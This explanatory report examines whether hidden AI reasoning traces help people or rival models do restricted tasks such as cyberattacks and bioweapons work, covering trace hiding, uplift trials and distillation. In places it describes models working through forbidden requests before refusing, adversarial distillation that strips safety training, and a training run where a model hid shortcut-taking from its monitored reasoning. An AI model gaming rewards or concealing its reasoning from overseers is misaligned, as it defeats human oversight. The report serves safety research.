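# Does access to an AI model's reasoning traces help people do restricted tasks, and how is that help measured?

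## What are reasoning traces, and why do AI companies hide them?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers the user. In these steps, it restates the problem, tries an approach, checks the result and sometimes starts over. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI says a trace can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

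Most companies that sell access to reasoning models hide the full trace and show users only a shortened account of it, called a reasoning summary, or nothing. One reason they give is safety, since someone with full traces might make more progress on hacking or weapons than someone who saw only answers and summaries. Experiments can test whether full traces give this extra help, and how much.

The harmless example below shows how a reasoning trace, a summary and an answer differ. It uses a question from *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. A user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, which is the largest whole number that divides both. The summary and answer are shortened from that page, but the trace is made up because Anthropic does not release real ones.

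| Reasoning trace | Reasoning summary | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Need the largest number dividing both. Try factoring. 1071: digits add to 9, so 9 × 119, and 119 = 7 × 17. 462 = 2 × 231. Is 231 prime? No, its digits add to 6, so 3 × 77, which is 3 × 7 × 11. Shared factors are 3 and 7, so 21. Check another way. 1071 less twice 462 leaves 147. 462 less three times 147 leaves 21. 147 is exactly 7 × 21. Same result. The division method is easier to explain, so present that one. | Use the Euclidean algorithm (repeated division). The remainders are 147, 21 and 0, so the divisor is 21. | The greatest common divisor is 21, found by dividing repeatedly and keeping the remainders. |

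The summary gives the method and enough numbers for a reader to check it. It leaves out the factoring, the doubt about 231 and the choice of which method to present, none of which a reader needs here. On a hard problem, the omitted part could be most of the work, including which approaches failed, how the model detected the failure and what it tried next.

A trace may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) reported that models very often act on factors they never mention in their traces. This is a serious problem for people who use traces to check a model's motives, but it matters less for misuse, because a trace that misdescribes the model's reasoning can still contain a working method.

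### Where the steps come from

Models learn to write useful traces largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports that this training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was failing. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without this training, solved 12%. The accuracy of o1 rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason.

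A reasoning trace is thus a written sample of an ability that was expensive to develop. Another developer who has many traces can use them as a shortcut, through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training that teaches a model to reproduce example texts. This is called distillation when the examples are another model's outputs. The model that supplies the outputs is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student.

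Distillation is usually ordinary engineering. Black Forest Labs, for example, distilled its premium image generator into smaller versions, according to CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington. CNAS notes that a developer can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask the teacher model and how often. Adversarial distillation is the same technique applied to another company's model without that company's permission.

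### Restricted tasks and uplift

A restricted task is one that an AI company tries to stop its models from helping with, either for everyone or for all but approved users. Examples include writing code that exploits a software flaw and working on weapons. Safeguards are the measures the company uses to do this, such as training the model to refuse or filtering requests and replies.

Cyber tasks are hard to restrict because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Models have also gained those skills quickly. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges, security contests built around planted weaknesses, rose from 27% for OpenAI's August 2025 model to 76% for its November model.

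Uplift is how much better a person or a model does at a task with some aid than without it. The condition without the aid is the baseline, and an uplift figure means little if the baseline is unknown. When Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the baseline was a person with access to online information. People who also had the model got further, though every attempt still contained critical failures.

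Such a study measures how much the whole model helps. Uplift from the trace is only the extra help people get from the full trace when they already have the answer and the summary. A model could give large uplift even if its traces added nothing.

### From o1 to late 2026

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces from the day it announced the model, 12 September 2024, and showed users a model-written summary instead. It explained that it hoped to monitor the traces for warning signs, such as a model manipulating a user. This meant not training the model to keep its traces polite and within policy, because a model trained that way might stop writing down what it was doing. Without that training, traces may contain things the company would not let the model tell a customer, and OpenAI did not want users to see them. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

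OpenAI conceded that hiding the trace had disadvantages, and said it had tried to make up for them by teaching o1 to include useful ideas from the trace in its answer. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison complained that customers had to pay for reasoning tokens they could not read.

In January 2025, by contrast, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with the full traces visible. It also let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

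A month later Anthropic let users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet read its raw trace, but didn't commit to doing the same for later models. Anthropic argued that this would help people check answers, and that comparing a model's reasoning with its reply had already helped researchers look for deception. But it also worried that malicious users might study the trace to find better ways around the model's safeguards and, more speculatively, that a model that learned its reasoning would be displayed might start to hide some of it. Because of these concerns, Anthropic called the visible trace a research preview and left its later plans open.

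With the release, Anthropic also encrypted any part of the trace that touched on child safety, cyber attacks or dangerous weapons in a way that could do serious harm. The model could still write the passage and use it to reach a harmless answer, but the user saw a notice that the rest of the reasoning was unavailable. Anthropic expected this to happen rarely.

After this short experiment, Anthropic moved to summaries with the Claude 4 models in May 2025. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* describes the change for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. At first, Anthropic condensed only the longest traces, about one in twenty, and most users still saw the rest in full. Anthropic now offers no setting that returns the raw trace. A separate model writes the summaries, and on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, developers receive even the summary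 only if they request it.

OpenAI's practice in late 2026 is much the same. Developers who use GPT-6.2 Astra get a summary only if they request one, and OpenAI may require them to verify their organisation first. Google shows summaries of Gemini's thoughts and withholds the raw text, according to *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (Lu, Tsai and colleagues, 2026).

A company can hide a model's reasoning traces only when it runs the model on its own machines. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can read everything the model writes, and this includes OpenAI's downloadable model, gpt-oss. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that host the model can pass its full trace on to users, which OpenAI does not do for the models it hosts itself.

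### Three reasons for hiding traces

Companies tend to give only brief reasons for hiding reasoning traces. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says users see only summaries of the reasoning "for safety", and Anthropic said the Claude 4 summaries prevent misuse. Either phrase could cover several different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

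The most obvious motive for hiding traces is commercial. A rival that trains on a company's traces saves part of the cost of developing a model, whether the skill it copies is exploit writing or tax law. OpenAI named competitive advantage as a consideration from the start. In February 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests in an attempt to clone it, which Google called intellectual property theft. The commercial motive requires only that traces help train a competitor at something customers will pay for. Because this motive is enough to explain the hiding, the fact that companies hide traces tells us very little about whether the traces are dangerous.

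The second reason is that the text of a trace may itself be harmful to show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were partially encrypted for this reason. The worry follows fairly directly from how companies treat traces in training. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* repeats OpenAI's commitment not to train directly on the traces of its most advanced models, so that monitoring stays useful. A model may then refuse in its answer after working through part of the forbidden problem in its trace. Researchers can check how often this happens by comparing traces with answers, and whether the leftover material is useful by giving both to people who attempt the task.

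The third is that a copy may have the original's capabilities without its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the industry body of the leading AI companies, says that student models can keep the teacher's strong coding skills but little or none of its safety training. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) raises the same concern about illicit copies, as does OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the OpenAI document, the argument is that a model that can find software flaws or assist with biology is useful to defenders and researchers but also to people who mean harm, and there is no guarantee that a copy will refuse to help those people as the original can.

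This argument depends on whether training on traces gives a student model restricted skills that it would not have gained from answers and summaries. That could be true even if no single trace contains anything dangerous, and it can be tested by training one student model on traces and another on answers and summaries, then comparing their skills. The companies that make the argument also profit from keeping traces secret, which doesn't make them wrong but is a reason to rely on experiments rather than company announcements.

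### Reading and training

Traces could therefore give uplift in two ways. A person can read them, or a developer can train another model on them. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026), extraction (getting a model or service to reveal a trace that the provider hides) can expose information that the model kept out of its answer and help others reproduce the model's capabilities.

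Someone who reads traces for help with a task may need only one, provided it covers that task and they understand it well enough to act on it. Training another model on traces takes a large collection of them, as well as computing power. The Frontier Model Forum says the new model's capability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power the developer has. Once trained, the model can be used by other people, including those who could not have understood the traces themselves.

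A measure that works against one route can also fail against the other. Anthropic's encryption in Claude 3.7 Sonnet hid hazardous passages from readers but left all the harmless reasoning visible, so a developer who wanted to train a student model on Claude's general problem-solving could have collected as much of that reasoning as the service allowed.

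## Can a person do more by reading a trace than by reading the answer?

Traces sometimes contain dangerous material that the model left out of its answer. Researchers have established this by grading the trace and the answer separately, usually with another model as the grader. Only an experiment with people can show whether a reader could do more with that material than with the answer and a search engine. The main published trials compare people who have a language model with people who don't, so they provide only indirect evidence about traces.

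### Why traces contain things that answers leave out

Companies train their models to give safe answers but mostly don't train the traces to be safe. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reasoning Shield* that the rewards in reinforcement learning depend mainly on whether the answer is accurate and safe. A model therefore earns the full reward even if it works out half of a forbidden request in its trace before refusing.

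OpenAI and Google also avoid penalising the trace, since a model may respond by hiding what it does, and Google has seen this happen. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well on a task without properly doing it) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that mentions of shortcuts in the traces fell by 61% over the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the trace, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause.

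This was one small run, separate from any production model, and it concerned cheating rather than dangerous knowledge. A similar penalty might even work as intended against misuse, since a reader can't copy a step the model never writes down, but the developer would lose oversight.

### Unsafe traces behind safe answers

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared the safety of DeepSeek-R1's traces, which anyone can read, with that of its answers. They gave the model four sets of harmful requests, split each reply into trace and answer, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge both parts with the same instructions. On three of the four sets, a text counted as safe only if it contained no information that would help with the request. They repeated the test on R1-70b, a smaller model that DeepSeek made from Meta's Llama 3.3 by distillation.

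The table gives the share of answers and traces that GPT-4o judged safe.

| Requests | Number in set | R1 answers | R1 traces | R1-70b answers | R1-70b traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches of laws and company policies | 5,694 | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Running harmful code | 500 | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| Requests disguised to get past safeguards | 810 | 33.2% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |

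The traces were less safe than the answers on every set and for both models. The gap was widest for the disguised requests, at about 14 percentage points.

These figures also give a minimum for how often R1 gave a safe answer after an unsafe trace. For disguised requests, 33.2% of its answers were safe but only 18.9% of its traces were, so at least 14.3% of the requests produced both an unsafe trace and a safe answer. That is at least 43% of the safe answers in the set. The same calculation gives at least 22% of the safe answers for harmful code and 6% for breaches of laws and policies. The true shares could be higher, because each safe trace that led to an unsafe answer reduces the difference between the two percentages.

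The small gaps are less reliable. On the cyberattack set, the 2.6-point difference for R1 is about ten requests. The scoring also seems to vary between tests. Elsewhere in the paper, R1 complied with 74% of the disguised requests, which would mean 26% of its answers were safe, but the table lists 33%.

R1 also gave unsafe answers to more than 92% of the cyberattack requests, so an attacker would rarely have needed the trace. Traces matter more when a model refuses reliably. OpenAI's o3-mini answered safely on 81% of the same requests, but OpenAI hides its traces. Zhou and colleagues compared traces with answers only for the two R1 models. In August 2026, researchers found hazardous content in the hidden traces of commercial models that had answered safely.

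Some of these traces would help a reader more than others. Zhou and colleagues describe two main patterns. In one, the model works through the harmful request and identifies the problem only at the end. When asked how to break into an organisation's network, R1 listed several approaches in its trace, then noted that this was illegal and refused. In the other, the model identifies the problem early and looks for a harmless alternative. When a user wanted to reword articles so that plagiarism checkers would miss the copying, R1 planned advice on legitimate paraphrasing. Its trace touched on the subject of the request without solving it. Zhou and colleagues consider the late refusals more serious, but readers can't tell from a single safety rate how many of the unsafe traces were late refusals.

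*Reasoning Shield* includes this distinction in its scoring. Li and colleagues collected 9,200 requests with their traces from eight reasoning models and sorted them into three levels. A safe trace poses no risk of misuse. A potentially harmful one hints at a method but lacks enough detail to carry it out. A harmful one contains specific instructions that someone could follow. Three safety researchers labelled the 2,200 test examples by hand and agreed fairly well with one another.

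Li and colleagues also found that filters built for answers work badly on traces. They scored filters by F1, which combines the share of unsafe texts a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A perfect score is 100. Meta's LlamaGuard-4 scored 45.3 on answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.0 on that model's traces. Traces are much longer than answers, and a filter can miss a page of unsafe reasoning that ends in a safe conclusion. A small filter that Li and colleagues trained on traces scored much higher, averaging 81.4 on traces from four commercial models that were not represented in its training data.

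These results don't measure how often commercial models write dangerous traces. Li and colleagues deliberately chose about equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts for their first comparison of filters. They also counted mere hints as unsafe in the main scores, so a filter could score well without distinguishing a hint from a usable instruction.

### From harmful text to uplift

A grader marks a trace as harmful by judging its text, without anyone trying to use it. R1's trace about breaking into a network included approaches such as phishing emails and attacks through a supplier, which are both familiar from news reports. GPT-4o could reasonably label that text unsafe under its instructions, but reading it would give a person very little advantage over someone with a search engine.

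The information may also be wrong. A trace includes attempts that the model later abandoned, and it isn't always clear that they failed. An expert can skip these, but a novice might spend a week on one. Even a correct method is of limited use to someone who lacks the skill or equipment to carry it out.

A grader could also underrate a trace. A person who gets stuck may need to know which approaches failed and how the model detected the failures. A grader looking for dangerous instructions might overlook this information because a list of failed attempts contains no recipe. Automated scoring of harmful answers can measure some of these qualities, but not what a particular reader would manage to do.

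### How trials measure uplift in people

A human uplift trial works much like a drug trial. Researchers randomly assign people to two groups, so that differences in skill and motivation tend to even out. One group gets a language model and the internet, while the control group gets only the internet, because an attacker without the model could still search the web. Both groups attempt the same task. Ideally, the scorers don't know which group each participant was in.

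Researchers often report the uplift as a ratio, where 2 means twice as many people succeeded with the model as without it, and 1 means the model made no difference. Because a small trial can produce a difference by chance, they add a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true effects that fit the results. If the interval includes 1, the trial has not ruled out that the model made no difference.

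OpenAI ran an early trial of this kind in 2024. Participants, some with access to GPT-4, wrote answers to questions about creating biological threats but did no laboratory work. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model and had no hidden trace, so the study matters here mainly as a template for later ones.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that most public studies with people had stopped at written tasks. In their study, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no protocols, and participants had to choose their own materials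 from a list that included irrelevant ones. All participants had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

The study did not show that models helped people finish. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly lowered or greatly raised the chance of finishing.

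Some intermediate results suggested a smaller effect. In cell culture, the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models than of the control group reached the step. An unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks suggested that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

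The result was quite different when the work was done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and over 17% for those who also had AI models. The paper describes the second group as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure in the two groups. The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.4.

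Only part of this study was a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds to work with or without models on the long coding and design problems. Another ten people, from subjects such as English and philosophy, answered many of the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between the two conditions from one task to the next. Switching reduces the effect of differences between people, but the results for those questions still come from only ten participants. On three of four question sets, novices with models also outscored experts who had only the internet. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so that comparison probably favours the novices.

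The two studies' results are reasonably consistent. Models can supply knowledge and help with reasoning, which was most of what the computer-based problems required. Laboratory work also requires manual skill and the ability to judge whether cells look healthy. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

Both studies, like OpenAI's 2024 study, compared people who had language models with people who did not. None of the three varied access to traces, so they can't measure how much a full trace adds for someone who already has the answer and the summary.

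In the laboratory trial, people could question several models for weeks with the filters off, which is much more help than one leaked trace. Heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture. Access to the models barely changed how many people finished, so a trace from a model of the same generation probably wouldn't have changed it much either. The trial tested novices doing hands-on work with models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about experts, tasks done entirely on a computer or the much stronger models of late 2026.

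For a long virology problem, Zhang and colleagues gave the published paper that documented the method to both people with models and people without them. People with models scored 0.534 on average and people without them 0.582, which is no meaningful difference. The researchers suspect that the paper had already supplied most of what a model could offer, though an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also make the result harder to interpret. A trace might likewise add little when the answer already explains the method well.

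People also left much of the models' help unused. On a set of molecular biology questions, the best model working alone scored 0.492, while novices with models averaged 0.253. Giving novices thousands more words to read might not be the best way to help them, and a trace full of second thoughts could make them distrust a correct answer. But responses from people with models more often showed that a major error had been corrected. If models helped by catching errors, a trace that shows a model catching its own errors might help further.

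### A trial that would isolate the trace

To measure uplift from the trace, researchers would need three groups working on the same tasks with the same model. One group would see only the answers, another would also see summaries of the traces, and a third would see the answers, summaries and full traces. The most important comparison is between the full-trace and summary groups, since most companies already show summaries or offer them on request. Comparing the summary and answer-only groups would show how much the summaries help. A fourth group with only the internet would help researchers judge the size of the model's total effect, but it isn't essential.

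The researchers would have to separate the tasks the model refuses from those it complies with, because an average over both could hide a large effect in one of them. When the model refuses, its answer contains nothing useful, so the trial tests whether leaked material in the trace helps people more than a web search does. The trial tests something different when the model complies, namely whether reading the model's reasoning helps people apply an answer they already have.

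They would also have to decide whether participants can talk to the model. With a fixed set of replies, everyone sees the same answer and only the extra text differs, so the comparison is clean. A live trial would be more realistic, since real users can ask follow-up questions. It would probably also find a smaller effect, because participants without the trace could ask why a step works or what to do when it fails.

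The number of participants depends on the size of the effect that the researchers want to detect. Let p be the success rate with summaries and q the rate with full traces. A standard approximation for the number of people in each group is

n = 8.56 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

The constant 8.56 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a benefit when there is none and a 90% chance of detecting a real one. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and calculated a sample size of 75 people per group. The formula gives a similar number, 73, for those rates.

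Suppose 40% of people succeed with answers and summaries, and full traces raise this to 50%. The numerator is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49, and the denominator is 0.10² = 0.01. Dividing them gives 49, and multiplying by 8.56 gives about 420 people per group. The table shows how quickly this number grows as the effect shrinks.

| Success with summaries | Success with full traces | People per group | Total for three groups |
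|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 103 | 309 |
| 40% | 50% | 420 | 1,260 |
| 40% | 45% | 1,670 | 5,010 |

Detecting a gain of ten points would thus take about eight times as many people as the laboratory trial had, and each participant in that trial worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Computer tasks that take an afternoon would be far more practical. One option is security contests with planted weaknesses, where participants can attempt real exploits without putting anyone's systems at risk.

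The difficulty of the tasks matters too. Hong and colleagues expected almost a fifth of their control group to finish the core tasks, but fewer than 7% did, so the trial could detect only a very large effect. Detecting even a doubling from 5% to 10% would take about 470 people per group. A pilot study could find tasks that some people fail and others complete.

Researchers could also get more information from each participant by scoring the steps people reach as well as whether they finish, which is how Hong and colleagues found most of their evidence of progress. They could also have each person attempt several tasks and show the full trace for only some of them, which would reduce the effect of differences in skill. But people may learn a technique from one trace and use it on the next task without a trace, so the tasks would need to differ from one another and be given in random order.

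Researchers could run the trial without a company revealing its hidden traces. They could use a model with downloadable weights, such as gpt-oss or DeepSeek-R1, and have a second model write the summaries, as Anthropic does for Claude.

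## Why does training on traces teach a model more than training on answers?

A student model learns by predicting its teacher's text one token at a time. If that text includes the trace, the student practises each step of a solution. A student trained only on answers has to work out the steps itself, and often can't. Most experiments on ordinary tasks find that traces teach more, but researchers disagree about why. The reason matters for misuse because if students mainly learn a general way of working, a trace about a harmless problem could help a model with a restricted one.

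### How distillation works

A developer first chooses questions and collects the teacher's outputs. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave hard maths and programming problems to QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. They checked its answers against known solutions or by running the code, and kept the about 17,000 outputs that reached the right answer.

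The developer then trains the student. At each position in the teacher's text, the student sees the question and everything the teacher wrote up to that point, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's weights so that the token the teacher actually wrote becomes more likely. The number that training tries to reduce is called the loss:

loss = −Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

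The sum covers every token in the teacher's text, and p is the probability the student gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a token the student predicted with certainty adds 0 to the loss, one it gave a 50% chance adds 0.69, and one it gave 10% adds 2.30. Tokens the student predicts badly also cause the largest changes to its weights, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) show in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*.

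Adding the trace changes what the student has to predict. Let q be the question, r the trace and a the answer.

Answers only: loss = −log p(a | q)

Traces and answers: loss = −log p(r | q) − log p(a | q, r)

A student model trained only on answers must learn to go from the question to the answer in one step. Training on traces teaches it to write out the intermediate steps and then use them to reach the answer. On a new question, the student has no teacher's trace, so it writes its own and works from that.

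### A multiplication example

An answer-only example contains just the line 473 × 86 = 40678. A trace might also show that 473 × 6 = 2838, that 473 × 80 = 37840, and that the two add up to 40678.

The hundreds digit of the answer, 6, is hard to get in one step. It comes from 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80, plus 6 carried from the columns to the right, which makes 86. The carried 6 depends on three more products, so the student has to combine five of the six single-digit products at once. The trace breaks this into smaller steps. For example, to write the hundreds digit of 2838, the student needs only 4 × 6 and a carried 4.

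The table compares two imaginary students, using made-up probabilities. The student trained only on answers knows the first and last digits and guesses the three in between. The student trained on traces has learned each step and gets any single digit right 99% of the time.

| | Trained on answers | Trained on traces and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to write | 40678 | 2838, 37840, 40678 |
| Digits to predict | 5 | 14 |
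| Probability of each correct digit | 1 for two digits, 0.1 for three | 0.99 |
| Loss on those digits | 6.91 | 0.14 |
| Chance that every digit is right | 0.1% | 87% |

The second student writes almost three times as many digits and still does far better, because each digit is easy to get right. But the chance of making a mistake somewhere grows with the length of the trace. If the chance of getting each digit right were 90%, the chance of getting all 14 right would fall to 23%. A weak student may therefore gain little from traces.

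Real models have much the same trouble with multiplication. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model to multiply pairs of four-digit numbers. Trained on answers alone, it got less than 1% of the problems right. It learned the digits at both ends of the answer but never the four in the middle. A larger version trained the same way did no better.

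Bai and colleagues trained the small model with the steps included at first, then removed them a few at a time, and it reached 100% accuracy. By the end it gave the answer without writing any steps, so the traces had taught it a calculation it could do internally. The researchers also got perfect accuracy with no written steps by training the model to keep track of a running sum. The model had been missing the intermediate values, and a trace is one way to supply them.

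*CoT Information* (2025) gives a mathematical account of the same advantage. A student has to rule out methods that look right but aren't. Suppose a faulty method gives a wrong answer to 1% of questions but makes a wrong step on 20% of them. Exposing the fault would take about 100 answers on average, but only about five traces. The paper expresses the value of a trace relative to an answer as a ratio, which is never less than 1. This result assumes that some method available to the student reproduces every trace and answer exactly. Real students often have no such method, and for them traces can do harm.

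### Traces against answers in practice

In several experiments, researchers have trained the same student model with and without traces. Lù and Reddy (2026), in *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, trained a small model to do tasks on websites. Li, Cao and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on maths, as did Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, used questions that require combining facts from several passages.

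The table gives each student's score in per cent. Size is in billions of weights.

| Study and test | Student's size | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on traces and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lù and Reddy, web tasks | 9 | 31.0 | 33.6 | 41.5 |
| Li, Cao and colleagues, average of four maths tests | 32 | 54.2 | 49.5 | 66.3 |
| Boizard and colleagues, open-ended maths | 7 | – | 45.0 | 66.3 |
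| Boizard and colleagues, open-ended maths | 14 | – | 53.6 | 74.7 |
| Li, Shi and colleagues, the kind of question trained on | 8 | 34.2 | 56.2 | 42.6 |
| Li, Shi and colleagues, a different question set | 8 | 51.6 | 47.9 | 52.1 |

(The 54.2 is the average of the four scores that Li, Cao and colleagues list. Their own table prints 56.7, which doesn't match those scores.)

In the web study, the teacher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which worked on copies of six sites, including a forum and an online shop. Lù and Reddy kept its 2,322 successful runs. The "answer" at each step was an action, such as clicking a button, and the trace was the reasoning before it, which averaged about 1,000 characters. Training on the actions alone raised the student's success rate by 2.6 points, or about ten of the 381 test tasks, a gain that could be due to chance. Adding the traces raised it by a further 7.9 points.

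Training on partial traces gave worse results than training without traces. When Lù and Reddy cut each passage of reasoning to 500 characters, the student's success rate was 31.0%, the same as before training. At 250 characters, it was 26.8%. They suggest that the student learned to stop reasoning partway through. This could affect ordinary training, since developers often cut traces that exceed 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, according to *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026).

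In the web study, the student learned only from the reasoning Gemini made visible, because Google withholds the raw trace. In another run, Gemini had a larger thinking budget, and a student trained on those outputs succeeded on 24.4% of tasks. Lù and Reddy suspect that Gemini did more of its reasoning internally and wrote less of it down. If so, the main result may understate what the raw traces would teach, but nobody outside Google could test this with Gemini as the teacher.

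The studies also differ in what counts as an answer. Li, Cao and colleagues deleted the trace but kept the teacher's final solution, including its step-by-step explanation. The student still ended up worse at maths than before training. They think students need examples of a model noticing and recovering from a mistake, which a tidy explanation leaves out.

In the cleanest comparison, Boizard and colleagues gave one teacher, Qwen3-235B, the same questions with its reasoning mode on and then off. Training on the traces raised the scores of the two larger students by 21 points. The design probably overstates the benefit of traces a little, because a teacher that reasons first is also likely to give better answers, so the two sets of examples may have differed in quality as well as format.

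Training on traces also takes more computing power, because they were 5 to 20 times as long as the plain answers. A developer could use the same computing power to train a larger student on answers. On open-ended maths, a student with 7 billion weights trained on answers did about as well as one with 1.5 billion trained on traces, and took less computing power to train. Once computing power is counted, traces have less of an advantage than the table suggests, at least for small models. However, the difference in efficiency shrank as the students grew, and a developer doesn't need traces for every example. Students still got most of the benefit when only the last quarter of the training examples had traces.

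Li, Shi and colleagues report the clearest exception. Answers worked much better than traces when the test questions were like those used in training. On a different set of questions, the student model trained only on answers did worse than before training, while the one trained on traces did not. The answer-only student may have learned habits that helped only on the first kind of question.

Details of that study help explain why its traces taught so little. The traces came from the student's own correct attempts, so they contained no reasoning from a stronger model. The loss also gave the answers little weight. If a trace has 990 tokens and the answer has 10, the answer accounts for only 1% of the tokens the student is trained on. When Li, Shi and colleagues had another model improve the traces and gave the answers extra weight, the student scored 58.4% on the first set and 68.6% on the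 second, beating answer-only training on both.

### Structure or content

A trace contains facts and calculations, but it also has a structure of attempts, checks and corrections. Li, Cao and colleagues argue that student models learn mainly from this structure. They took 4,618 correct maths traces, damaged them in various ways and trained a separate copy of the student model on each version.

| Training traces | Average maths score |
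|---|---|
| Undamaged | 66.3 |
| Traces that reached wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" removed, with the sentences around them | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| Every digit replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

The student model learned almost as much from traces in which most of the digits were random as from correct traces. It learned far less when the steps were in the wrong order, even though each step was sound. But the claim in the paper's title that content doesn't matter is too strong, because the student's performance collapsed when every digit was replaced.

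The multiplication example suggests why order matters. A model writes from left to right, so it can use only what it has already written. If the trace gave 40678 first and the two rows afterwards, the student would again have to produce the answer in one step. In a similar test, Ding and colleagues moved conclusions ahead of the reasoning that led to them and removed phrases such as "hmm" and "wait", while keeping nearly all the information. On the 2024 AIME, the score of a 14-billion-weight student fell from 43.8% to 25.8%, and that of a 32-billion-weight student from 54.2% to 46.9%. In a small survey, most people who compared the two versions found them about equally informative, so rewriting a trace can apparently make it much less useful to a student model without making it less useful to a person.

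Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, went further and questioned whether the steps need to relate to the problem at all. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models saw only the correct path. Others also saw a trace listing each square examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. For a third group, the researchers swapped the traces between mazes, so each maze came with a trace of a search through a different one.

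Models trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for models trained with the correct traces and 83.3% for those trained with the swapped traces. On some unfamiliar types of maze, the swapped traces had a large advantage. The models trained on them never wrote a valid trace, even when they found the path.

This seems to contradict Li, Cao and colleagues, whose student model did very badly after training on steps from other problems. But they mixed steps from many problems into each incoherent trace, while each maze model was trained on whole traces in their original order. Valmeekam and colleagues also found that a mixture of correct and swapped traces worked worse than either kind alone, and concluded that consistency matters more than meaning. A trace of any consistent form may let the model do more computation before it answers.

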